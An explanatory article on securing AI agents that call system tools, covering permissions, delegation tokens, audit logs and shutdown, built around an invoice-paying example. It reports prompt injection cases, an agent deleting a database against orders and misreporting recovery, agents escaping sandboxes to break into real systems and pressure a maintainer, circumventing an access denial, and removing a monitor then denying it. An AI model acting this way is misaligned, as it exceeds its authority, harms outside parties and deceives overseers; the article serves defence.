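# Security requirements for AI agents that call system tools: permissions, human intervention and emergency shutdown

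## What is an AI agent that calls system tools?

An AI agent is an AI model combined with software that lets it take actions, step by step, towards a goal. The model is usually a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The added software lets an agent pay an invoice, for example, rather than just explain how to pay it. Agents act through system tools, which are functions that work on a device or a cloud service, such as a command line, file access, an e-mail account or a payment interface. Firms use agents to write software, handle customer cases, maintain servers and process bills. Engineers, security agencies and, more recently, lawmakers have begun to set out what protections such agents should have.

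Granados (2026), writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, describes working with a model that has no tools. The model suggests a list of steps, and the user carries them out by opening the calendar, finding the document and sending the e-mail. Tools remove this slow manual work, but the user doing it was also a safeguard, who might notice that a supplier's bank details looked odd before typing them in.

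### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the mechanism in Codex CLI, an OpenAI programming agent that runs on the user's own computer. The software around the model, called the harness, first assembles a prompt, the text that the model will read. The prompt contains standing instructions, a list of available tools, the folder in which the agent is working, and the user's request. The model then returns either an answer for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a named tool with given arguments. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and sends the updated prompt back to the model. This loop repeats until the model returns an answer instead of a tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

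A tool call is a short structured record. An agent that pays bills might produce this one:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "name": "pay_invoice",
  "arguments": {
    "supplier": "Harlow Timber",
    "invoice": "2291",
    "amount": 480.00,
    "currency": "GBP"
  },
  "call_id": "call_0417"
}
```

The name selects the tool, the arguments supply the details, and the identifier at the end lets the harness match the result to the request. The record is text, and no payment happens until the harness acts on it, so other software or a person can always step in between the request and the action.

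Tools vary widely in how much they let an agent do. The invented `pay_invoice` tool does one thing. Codex's default tool is a shell, a command line that takes the command to run as its main argument, so the agent can use it to run almost any program on the machine.

The prompt also grows as the agent works. Codex sends the full history with each new query, so a sentence from a file read at the third step, including one written by an attacker, is still part of the model's input at the thirtieth. It may no longer be there if the harness has condensed the conversation, as Codex does when it gets too long.

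### A bookkeeping agent, on a laptop and in the cloud

Suppose a furniture maker with a dozen staff sets up an agent to handle supplier invoices. The agent reads suppliers' e-mails, opens the attached invoices and compares them with the firm's orders. It can also pay the invoices. The office manager used to do this work herself and is still responsible for it.

At first the agent runs on the office manager's laptop. According to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security staff, a harness on a local machine may run shell commands, operate a browser and work on files. The model often runs elsewhere, so prompts and tool results may travel to the model provider. Some agents also control the screen, with the harness sending the model a picture of the display and turning the model's replies into clicks and keystrokes. If the agent runs under the office manager's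 own account, it can open anything she can unless it is further limited. That includes the payroll folder, her saved passwords and the browser window in which she has logged in to the bank, very little of which has anything to do with invoices.

Some months later the firm moves the agent to the cloud so that it can work overnight. The harness now runs on a server and can't reach the files on the laptop. The agent has a service account (an account for a program instead of a person) and a set of keys to programming interfaces, which give it access to the company mailbox, the accounting database and the bank's payment service. The mailbox may hold everyone's correspondence and the database every customer's record, so the agent may now have access to more people's data than before. Closing the laptop no longer stops the agent. In some setups, a harness in the cloud directs tools that remain inside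 the firm's own network.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that the same agent has different access and stakes on a company laptop than on a personal phone. It treats the model as one of an agent's four layers, along with the harness, the tools and the environment, and warns that an attacker can exploit a well-trained model through a weakness in any of the other three.

OpenAI cautions that a harness provides no isolation by itself. Codex has a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach, but Bolin notes that it covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies. Tools the user adds from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

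Those added tools usually come through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside systems. In the example, the mail provider, the accounting package and the bank might each run an MCP server, a program that publishes a list of tools and the arguments they take. The harness fetches the list, includes it in the prompt and forwards the model's calls to the right server. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits, and Amazon's cloud division, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Cloudflare all publicly backed its new release. Downloads are only a rough measure of use because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but the protocol is clearly widely used.

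In the July version, each request now carries the name of the tool in its header, so a network gateway can allow or refuse a call without reading the body. The arguments stay in the body, however, so a gateway that reads only headers could not distinguish a payment of £480 from one of £48,000. A server can also respond to a call by requesting input from the user before it continues. Supabase, a database company, welcomed this as a way to ask for confirmation before a query deletes data.

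The list of tools can also change. An MCP server may alter what it offers during a conversation, and OpenAI points out that an update may give a read-only connector the ability to write. The accounting connector may therefore later be able to do things it could not do when the firm approved it.

### Why ordinary program security is not enough

The software that firms have long trusted with payments applies rules that its developers fixed in advance, and it stops when an input falls outside them. An AI agent instead interprets what it reads and chooses its next step accordingly. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that finds a notice that the firm's document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The agent tries to renew the subscription because invoice processing depends on it. The vendor may be on the approved list and the sum within the limit, and each component would allow the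 payment, but nobody authorized the agent to commit the firm to a contract. Conventional software would have stopped, and an employee would probably have asked before renewing.

An AI agent can cause harm without an attacker, but an attacker can also manipulate it because the model that chooses its next action reads text from strangers. For example, an invoice might contain a line in white text on a white background saying that the supplier has changed banks and that all open bills should be paid to the new account today. The office manager wouldn't see this line, but the model would read it and might make a tool call that pays the wrong account.

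In prompt injection, an agent reads text in a page, file or message as data and then follows it as an instruction. The term dates from 2022. Specialists often call it "indirect" prompt injection when, as here, the text comes in through outside content and the attacker never interacts with the agent directly.

Older software has a similar weakness that programmers have learned to fix. In SQL injection, a visitor to a website types database commands into an ordinary form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command separate from the visitor's text, so the database can never treat the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix. A model receives one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of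 words) and predicts the next token. Nothing inside the model marks some tokens as instructions and others as material to work on.

Developers try to add the distinction from outside. Codex, for instance, gives each item in its initial prompt a role that indicates how much weight the item should have. The system's instructions have the most weight, and the user's have less. Developers also train models to prioritize instructions over anything in the data that looks like an instruction. David C accepts that such methods make attacks harder, but doubts that they can ever eliminate the vulnerability. He advises designers to plan for the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use every tool that the agent has.

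He bases his argument on how the models work, and says only that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection properly. Testing is needed to find out how often attacks succeed against a particular agent. But even a low success rate is not reassuring when the agent can use a payment interface and the attacker can send as many e-mails as he likes.

The harm from a successful injection depends mostly on what the agent can do. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, observe that the same text can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. The hidden line in the invoice would do little harm if the agent could only read and sort.

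### Least privilege and the six controls

If nobody can guarantee which tool calls the model will generate, it makes sense to limit what the agent can do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) included least privilege among its design principles for protecting information on shared computers. The principle says that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error. Least privilege also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone has misused a privilege. Current practice also ends access when the task ends.

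For the furniture maker, least privilege might mean access to only the invoices mailbox, no shell access, and payments only to suppliers already on file. Joint guidance from Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain describes a hypothetical organisation that does the opposite. To reduce friction, it gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, e-mail and contracts. An attacker who takes over one minor tool in the agent's workflow inherits all of that access and can change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

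The principle is harder to apply to agents because choosing "the least set" of permissions requires knowing the job beforehand. That is reasonable for a payroll program that does the same thing every month, but much of an agent's appeal is that it can handle jobs nobody has fully spelled out. The agencies list this among the traits that set agents apart. As a result, permissions tight enough to be safe will sometimes block useful work.

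The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice would let the furniture maker's agent sort invoices but probably not pay them. OpenAI, which sells agents, would let one process routine invoices as long as new commitments go to a person. Which advice the firm should follow depends a good deal on how well the other safeguards work.

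Several of those have forerunners in the 1975 paper too. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted the system to check every access to every object. They discussed tamperproof records of break-ins, and warned that a clever attacker could erase the traces. They also saw that withdrawing access from someone in the middle of a task is awkward, since letting him finish may be unacceptable and cutting him off may cause severe disruption. Applied to agents, the requirements come down to six controls:

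- The agent has an identity of its own, so that the firm can tell its payments from the office manager's and see for whom it made them.
- Its permissions set out which tools, data and operations it may use, and for how long.
- A policy check outside the model allows, blocks or holds each tool call before it runs.
- Before a high-risk action, one that could do serious harm or that nobody can readily undo, the agent has to wait at an approval gate for a person to accept or refuse.
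- An audit log, which the agent cannot alter, records what it did, with whose authority and with what result.
- An emergency shutdown ends the agent's activity and its access at once, because, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out, telling an agent to stop is worth little if it can keep using its tools.

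## What has gone wrong when agents had access to real systems?

Documented failures of AI agents have four main causes. An agent may follow instructions planted by an outsider, or it may destroy something by mistake. Flaws in the software around the model may let someone else take control. An agent may also go beyond its task, as agents did in a series of laboratory tests in 2026 when they reached real companies and a government website. Some cases have more than one cause.

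### Instructions from an outsider

In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security described EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their e-mail, files and chats. An attacker only had to send an employee an e-mail containing instructions to the model. When the employee later asked about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve that e-mail along with confidential documents, follow the instructions and send the confidential material to the attacker. The employee didn't have to open the e-mail or click on anything.

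Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers and said it had affected no customers. EchoLeak therefore demonstrated possible harm, though in a product that many firms were already using. Microsoft filtered for injected instructions and restricted outgoing links, but the researchers got past both defenses. No other safeguard separated a stranger's text from the confidential files in the same prompt.

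This did not require Copilot to be able to make payments or delete anything. Without permission to make payments, the furniture maker's agent would still read strangers' e-mails alongside customer records, and it could leak those records if it had any way to send data out.

### A mistake with no attacker

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company whose service writes and runs programs from plain-language requests. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and got it back.

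The agent could write to the live database while it was still developing the program, so a mistake in development destroyed real records. Lemkin's ban on changes was only in the prompt, and nothing outside the model enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent plans without changing anything. Either measure would probably have prevented the deletion.

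A user who believed the false statement about recovery might have given up on the data. An agent's own account of what it did is poor evidence, which is one reason to keep a log the agent can't alter.

### Flaws in the agent's software

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat applications such as WhatsApp. Depending on how its owner sets it up, it can read files, run commands and use the owner's accounts. It spread quickly in early 2026. Between 14 and 28 April, China's vulnerability database recorded 111 flaws in it.

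Such a flaw can cause harm even if the model does exactly what its user wants. One that the project fixed in January let an attacker take over a user's agent, with all of its access, after the user opened a malicious link. Better checks on who may send commands to the harness would prevent such takeovers, and narrower permissions would limit the damage from undiscovered flaws.

The 111 entries record flaws rather than attacks, and they don't show how many users lost anything. OpenClaw's popularity and public code also attract people who look for flaws, so a product with fewer entries isn't necessarily safer.

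### Agents that went beyond their task

Most of the 2026 laboratory cases began as tests of hacking ability. Developers run these tests before releasing a model to learn what it could do if someone misused it. The agent typically has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden data. Testers often switch off some safeguards because they learn little about a model's abilities if it refuses the exercise.

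In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI hacking test escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained limited private data and credentials, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reported that they also entered four accounts on four other services. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

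The agents could use an internal service for installing software. OpenAI had not given them internet access or any means of communicating with one another, but they obtained both. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

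OpenAI found the same link with unsolvable tasks. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Some agents declined to take part. Another agent wrote in its reasoning that the task did not cover Hugging Face, and paused. It continued after a fellow agent posted a go-ahead, which it treated as authorization even though the fellow agent had no authority to grant it.

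The sandbox failed, and these tests lacked the monitoring that OpenAI used elsewhere. An internal team had noticed warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand how significant those signs were.

**Three organisations, from April 2026**

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which its models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but they could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment.

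The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In all four of its runs, its written reasoning eventually recognized that the system was real, and the attack continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. Its reasoning noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation.
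- An internal research model broke into one company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic sees a possible improvement in its newer models here, but cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. It considers the incidents more a failure of the harness and operations than of the models. Checking the internet connection before the tests, or monitoring them live, might have caught the problem. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

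**The Medicare portal, June 2026.** In an internal evaluation that was not a hacking test, OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), drawing on documents the government tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first failed to get non-public data from another health body. On 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, where it had no account or password.

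The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that it also viewed non-public aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The portal had a security weakness, and the agent lacked the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public models. Government systems also did not detect the intrusion. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine that failure.

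OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August but did not notify the Australian agency until 10 September, when it wrote to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff saw the e-mail the next day, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after OpenAI sent it.

**The AI Security Institute's tests, July 2026.** The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes ten runs in which agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

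In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure one of its maintainers to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were alert, not because a technical barrier prevented it.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, so the agents did not have to break out of anything. It had not told them to leave outside systems and people alone, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Its general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

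In most of these cases, the agent could not complete its task by the intended route, or its instructions implied that it couldn't. Faulty prompts caused this in some of AISI's runs, but agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had all the instructions they needed, so the prompts don't fully explain the behaviour. Obstacles such as expired passwords and missing files are also common in ordinary work. An agent that meets one should be able to report failure and stop, and its permissions should prevent it from looking for another way in.

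### Research models and ordinary products

EchoLeak, the Replit deletion and the OpenClaw flaws all involved products that people could use at the time. The laboratory cases involved models with reduced safeguards. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was for internal research only. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the models ran without the cyber safeguards, standing instructions and automatic action review that it uses in its products. The Medicare agent was also internal. Anthropic's models had their usual safety training but not the monitoring or classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous activity) used in public releases.

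We therefore can't conclude from the laboratory cases that a customer's agent would behave the same way. OpenAI later tested how readily a model attacked surrounding infrastructure and found that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal harness and standing instructions. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what happened. AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

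The two companies assessed their own products after the fact, and METR did not set out to verify OpenAI's claims. The companies' claims also imply that much of the protection comes from software around the model. A firm that buys access to a model and builds its own harness does not get ChatGPT's, so it may have to supply equivalent protection itself. Safety training alone did not stop Opus 4.7. The Medicare case is perhaps the most relevant to ordinary users, since the agent had a research question that any journalist might ask.

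### What security practitioners rank highest

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. More than 100 specialists contributed. The list runs as follows:

1. Agent goal hijack: an outsider changes what the agent is working towards, often by prompt injection.
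2. Tool misuse and exploitation: the agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way.
3. Identity and privilege abuse: the agent acts with authority that it should not have, or someone else exploits its authority.
4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities: a tool, model or other component from outside is unsafe.
5. Unexpected code execution: the agent runs code that nobody intended it to run.
6. Memory and context poisoning: false or hostile material enters what the agent stores and later relies on.
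7. Insecure inter-agent communication: agents accept forged or altered messages from one another.
8. Cascading failures: one error spreads through connected agents and systems.
9. Human-agent trust exploitation: people rely too readily on what an agent tells them.
10. Rogue agents: an agent departs from its intended purpose or limits.

EchoLeak belongs under the first entry, and the Replit deletion fits best under the second. The top three entries are close to the furniture maker's main worries, since its agent reads strangers' mail, can make payments and may have more access than it needs. The laboratory cases fit best under the last entry, although the Hugging Face attack also involved excess privileges and messages that agents should not have trusted.

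OWASP ranks rogue agents low, but this is weak evidence that they matter least. The ranking reflects expert judgement rather than a count of losses, and specialists drew it up before the laboratory cases of 2026. A new edition might well rank rogue agents higher. Prompt injection would still be just as urgent for a firm whose agent opens e-mail from the public.

### Why the cases give no rate of harm

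Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that led to unauthorized access, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's exercise, agents took unsanctioned action in ten of 122 runs, or about one in twelve. The rates differ largely because the two organisations counted different things under different conditions. Anthropic searched a large archive of runs in which a model might have reached the internet, while AISI gave agents open access and a difficult task. Neither rate can be used to predict how often an agent will make mistakes in other work, such as paying the wrong supplier when it processes invoices.

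Public cases are also an incomplete sample. Anthropic and OpenAI found intrusions that the victims had missed, but only when they searched old records. Companies may also keep quiet about what they find. In September 2026, researchers reported that OpenAI agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had published the story.

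Even the independent evidence has gaps. OpenAI limited METR's investigation to a period that excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published findings, although METR says that nothing important to the conclusions was removed without disclosure. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts to review and gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under investigation had falsified entries, all on a small scale.

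The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to establish which models were involved, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active. Those facts would make it easier to tell whether a laboratory incident could recur in a product. Calculating a rate of harm would also require data on how many agents are in use, what tasks they carry out, and the failures that now go unreported. After the first two laboratory disclosures in July, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler advised clients that the risk was no longer hypothetical, although the disclosures did not establish an industry pattern.

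## How can an action be traced to an agent and to the person it acts for?

When the furniture maker's agent runs on the office manager's laptop under her login, the bank records its payments as hers. If a £480 payment is wrong, the bank's records can't show whether she or the agent made it. The firm also can't give the agent a lower payment limit than hers, because both use the same login. And if the agent misbehaves, the obvious remedy, changing the password, locks her out as well.

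A cloud service account solves part of this, since the bank can now tell the agent from the office manager. But firms often let several programs share one account because separate accounts take more work to maintain. If the invoice agent, a backup script and an agent that chases late payers share an account and its key, the account's history doesn't show which of them acted, and withdrawing the key stops all three. The account name also doesn't show who asked for the work. To trace a payment, the firm needs the names of both the agent and the person, and the bank needs good evidence that both are correct.

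### How a person delegates authority to an agent

Delegation is the passing of a person's or an agent's authority to another agent, in whole or in part. Most of the machinery for it already exists in OAuth, a family of standards that lets one program use an account in another without the password. People use OAuth when they click a button that lets a calendar application read their e-mail. An extension called OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2020 as RFC 8693, covers programs that act for someone else. For the invoice agent it would work roughly like this:

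1. The office manager signs in to the firm's authorization server, which checks identities and issues tokens. A token is a short digital record that one program presents to another as evidence of what it may do. She agrees that the agent may pay invoices for her, and the harness receives a token that represents her.
2. The agent proves its own identity with a credential that belongs to it alone.
3. The harness sends both to the authorization server, along with the name of the service it wants to use and the operation it wants to carry out.
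4. The server checks whether this agent may act for this person in this way. If so, it issues and signs a new token that lasts perhaps ten minutes.
5. The harness attaches the new token to the tool call. The payment service checks the signature, and checks that the token is meant for this service, has not expired and covers the operation. If everything is in order, it makes the payment.

Decoded, the token from the fourth step might contain:

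```json
{
  "iss": "furniture-maker-authorization",
  "sub": "office-manager",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" },
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "scope": "pay_invoice",
  "iat": 1793671980,
  "exp": 1793672580,
  "jti": "tok_83f2"
}
```

The `sub` field names the person whose authority the agent is using, and `act` names the agent. The next two fields name the service and the permitted operation. A real firm would probably also restrict the operation by supplier and amount. The times are in seconds since the start of 1970. If anyone changes a field, the signature no longer matches and the payment service rejects the token.

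RFC 8693 also allows impersonation, in which the new token names only the user. This uses better cryptography than a borrowed login, but the payment service still can't tell that an agent was involved. A firm that wants to trace actions has to choose the form that names both the user and the agent.

The harness can hold the token and attach it to the call, so the model never needs access to the token. This is safer than putting it in the prompt, where an injected instruction might get the model to send it to someone. An ordinary token works for whoever holds it, which is the main reason to make it short-lived. Other OAuth extensions tie a token to a cryptographic key that the agent keeps, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

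Short-lived tokens can expire before an overnight agent, such as the furniture maker's, finishes its work. The office manager can sign in during the afternoon, and the authorization server can use her recorded consent to issue new tokens through the night. A payment made at two in the morning will then carry her name even though she was asleep, so her name in the token shows that she delegated the authority but not that she decided to make the payment.

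An agent can't prove its identity by remembering a password or answering a phone, so many firms give it a secret key in a file. Anyone who copies the file can pose as the agent. Workload identity avoids the stored secret. The cloud platform that launched the program records which program it is and where it runs, so the platform can issue it a signed credential that expires within hours or less. SPIFFE, an open standard, gives these credentials a common format so that services on different platforms can check them. The credential identifies the running software, so it remains valid even if an injected instruction changes what the software does.

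### Agents that start other agents

A harness may start sub-agents to handle parts of a large job. Suppose the invoice agent starts one to read a forty-page supplier statement. If it simply hands over its own token, the sub-agent can make payments while reading a document from outside the firm. The invoice agent should instead ask the authorization server for a narrower token. The sub-agent's permissions, *P*, should fall within both what its parent has and what its own task needs:

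*P*(sub-agent) ⊆ *P*(parent) ∩ *P*(task)

In this example, the new token only permits reading one file. It should also expire no later than the parent's token. If the server applies the rule at every level, no agent can have more authority than the agent that started it.

RFC 8693 records the chain of delegation by nesting one `act` field inside another, with the current agent on the outside. It treats the earlier agents as history, so a service deciding whether to allow a call considers only the user and the current agent. The standard lets each server set its own policy on whether a new token has narrower permissions than the original, and a badly configured server could issue a broader one.

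Macaroons, a token format that Google researchers introduced in 2014, build the shrinking into the token. Its holder can add a restriction, such as "read only", without contacting the server. Each addition replaces the token's signature with one computed from the old signature and the new restriction:

*s*ₙ₊₁ = HMAC(*s*ₙ, restriction)

Nobody has a practical way to reverse the HMAC function, so a sub-agent that receives only the newer signature can't recover the older one and remove the restriction.

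In a token system, a message from another agent, such as the go-ahead in the Hugging Face attack, gives the agent that reads it no new access, even if that agent takes it as permission. But this protects only services that check tokens properly, and the agents in that attack got into servers by exploiting weaknesses.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. Norm Hardy introduced the term in a 1988 paper about a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also tell it where to put debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user could not have written to that file directly. The compiler had authority from both its operators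 and the user, and had no way to indicate which it was using when it opened the file.

An agent with a powerful service account can expose data to people who aren't allowed to see it. If a warehouse worker asks for the payroll, the agent can open it even though the worker can't. Delegation largely solves this. The agent presents a token that names the worker, and the payroll service checks both the worker's rights and the agent's, then refuses the request because the worker lacks access.

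Prompt injection is harder to deal with because the person who hid the line in the invoice never asks for a token. The hidden instruction relies on authority that the office manager actually delegated to the agent. A narrow token still limits the damage. The agent can't use it to open the payroll folder, and if it covers only suppliers' existing bank accounts, the payment service will refuse to pay a new one. But a dishonest supplier could add a hidden line saying that the agreed price has risen from £480 to £840. If £840 is within the agent's limit, the payment passes every check on the token. It can then be traced to the agent and the office manager, but neither planned the fraud. An investigator has to check what the agent read to find out who did.

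### Identity projects in the United States and China

These methods predate today's agents, and there is no settled way to apply them to agents. In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper invited comments until 2 April on a possible project to demonstrate existing identity standards on agents. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme note for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference talk by Galluzzo (2026), one of the paper's authors.

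The project has moved slowly since. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has published a summary of the comments, opened an online resource hub and begun accepting feedback on a rolling basis. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"), still describes the project as potential and lists a draft project description as a later step. Firms therefore do not yet have a tested reference design from NIST.

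China has published GB/Z 185-2026, a series of specifications on how agents identify themselves, find one another and work together. Its standards authorities announced the series on 26 June 2026. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that the authorities want a unified identity framework for all AI agents.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) explains how the identity codes work. A registration provider verifies an agent, opens an account for it, assigns it a unique code and issues credentials. The provider can later update, suspend, reactivate or revoke the registration. Two agents must authenticate each other before they work together, and what they may do depends on their credentials and the result of that check. The credentials are essential because another program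 could copy the code.

The series almost certainly has seven parts, which cover the general architecture, identity codes, identity management, agent descriptions, discovery, interaction and the use of tools. The ministry describes seven parts, and SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* lists seven by number and title, from 185.1 to 185.7. Ma, in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, counted eight documents but named only seven subjects.

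A shared register would be most useful between organisations. If the timber supplier's agent contacted the furniture maker's agent, the furniture maker could check a code issued by a recognized provider, even if it had never dealt with that supplier. The code would identify the agent but not the person behind a particular request, so the firms would still need a record of delegation. Because the provider can suspend a registration, it also has considerable power over the agent's owner. Ma reports that 27 organisations, including Huawei and China Telecom, joined the first trials of the protocol in December 2025. The series is guidance for now, but officials plan to make the identity-code standards mandatory after trials. SESEC also expects work on standards for auditing agents.

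### What an audit log should record

Tokens expire within minutes, but questions about a payment may come up months later. The firm therefore needs an audit log, in which the entry for the Harlow Timber payment might be:

```json
{
  "entry": 88213,
  "time": "2026-11-03T02:14:09Z",
  "task": "task_0932",
  "agent": "invoice-agent",
  "versions": { "model": "m-14", "harness": "3.2", "instructions": "27" },
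  "on_behalf_of": "office-manager",
  "token_id": "tok_83f2",
  "tool": "pay_invoice",
  "call_id": "call_0417",
  "arguments": {
    "supplier": "Harlow Timber",
    "invoice": "2291",
    "amount": 480.00,
    "currency": "GBP"
  },
  "inputs": [
    { "id": "email_5521", "hash": "b7e0...44ac" },
    { "id": "invoice_2291.pdf", "hash": "08fd...c319" }
  ],
  "policy_check": "allowed",
  "approval": "not required",
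  "result": "paid",
  "bank_reference": "BR-70416",
  "previous_hash": "9c41...e07b",
  "hash": "52da...1f38"
}
```

The entry contains the token's identifier but not the token, because anyone who read a live token in the log could use it. It records the versions of the model and its standing instructions because either may change between the payment and the complaint. The `inputs` field lists what the agent had read, where an investigator would look for a hidden instruction. The bank's reference lets the firm compare the entry with a record that neither the agent nor its harness controls.

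The log needs to include refused calls too. SecurityBrief New Zealand describes an agent inside OpenAI that met an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. The agent split the construction of a payload into small steps, none of which looked obviously wrong by itself. It eventually switched to an approach that complied with the restriction. A reviewer who saw only the successful final step would have missed the earlier attempts, and one who read each step separately might have missed them too. The task number in the example helps a reviewer read the steps together.

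### How chained hashes reveal tampering

An intruder who diverted a payment would probably want to alter the entry afterwards. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short value of fixed length, and even a tiny change to the data produces a completely different value. In a chained log, each entry's hash depends on its own contents and on the hash before it:

*h*ₙ = H(*entry*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

If someone changes £480 to £48 in entry 88213, the stored hash no longer matches the contents. They can calculate a new hash, but entry 88214 still contains the old one, so they would have to change that entry and every one after it.

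An intruder who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate all the later hashes in seconds, so chaining alone is little protection. The firm should regularly copy the latest hash to a place that the log's administrators can't change, such as an outside auditor's system. A rewritten chain will not match that copy. The firm can also use the copy to detect whether anyone has deleted the newest entries, since deleting them leaves a shorter but valid chain.

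Hashes can reveal changes to the log but can't restore the original entries, so the firm also needs backups. Hashes also can't detect an action that was never logged or an entry that was false from the start. The harness or the payment service, rather than the model, should therefore write the entries.

### Why the agent's explanation is not proof

When asked why it made a payment, an agent may give a plausible but inaccurate account of what produced the tool call, because the model generates its answer as new text from the conversation so far. Replit's agent gave its user false information about whether he could recover his data. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a case in which an agent at OpenAI removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

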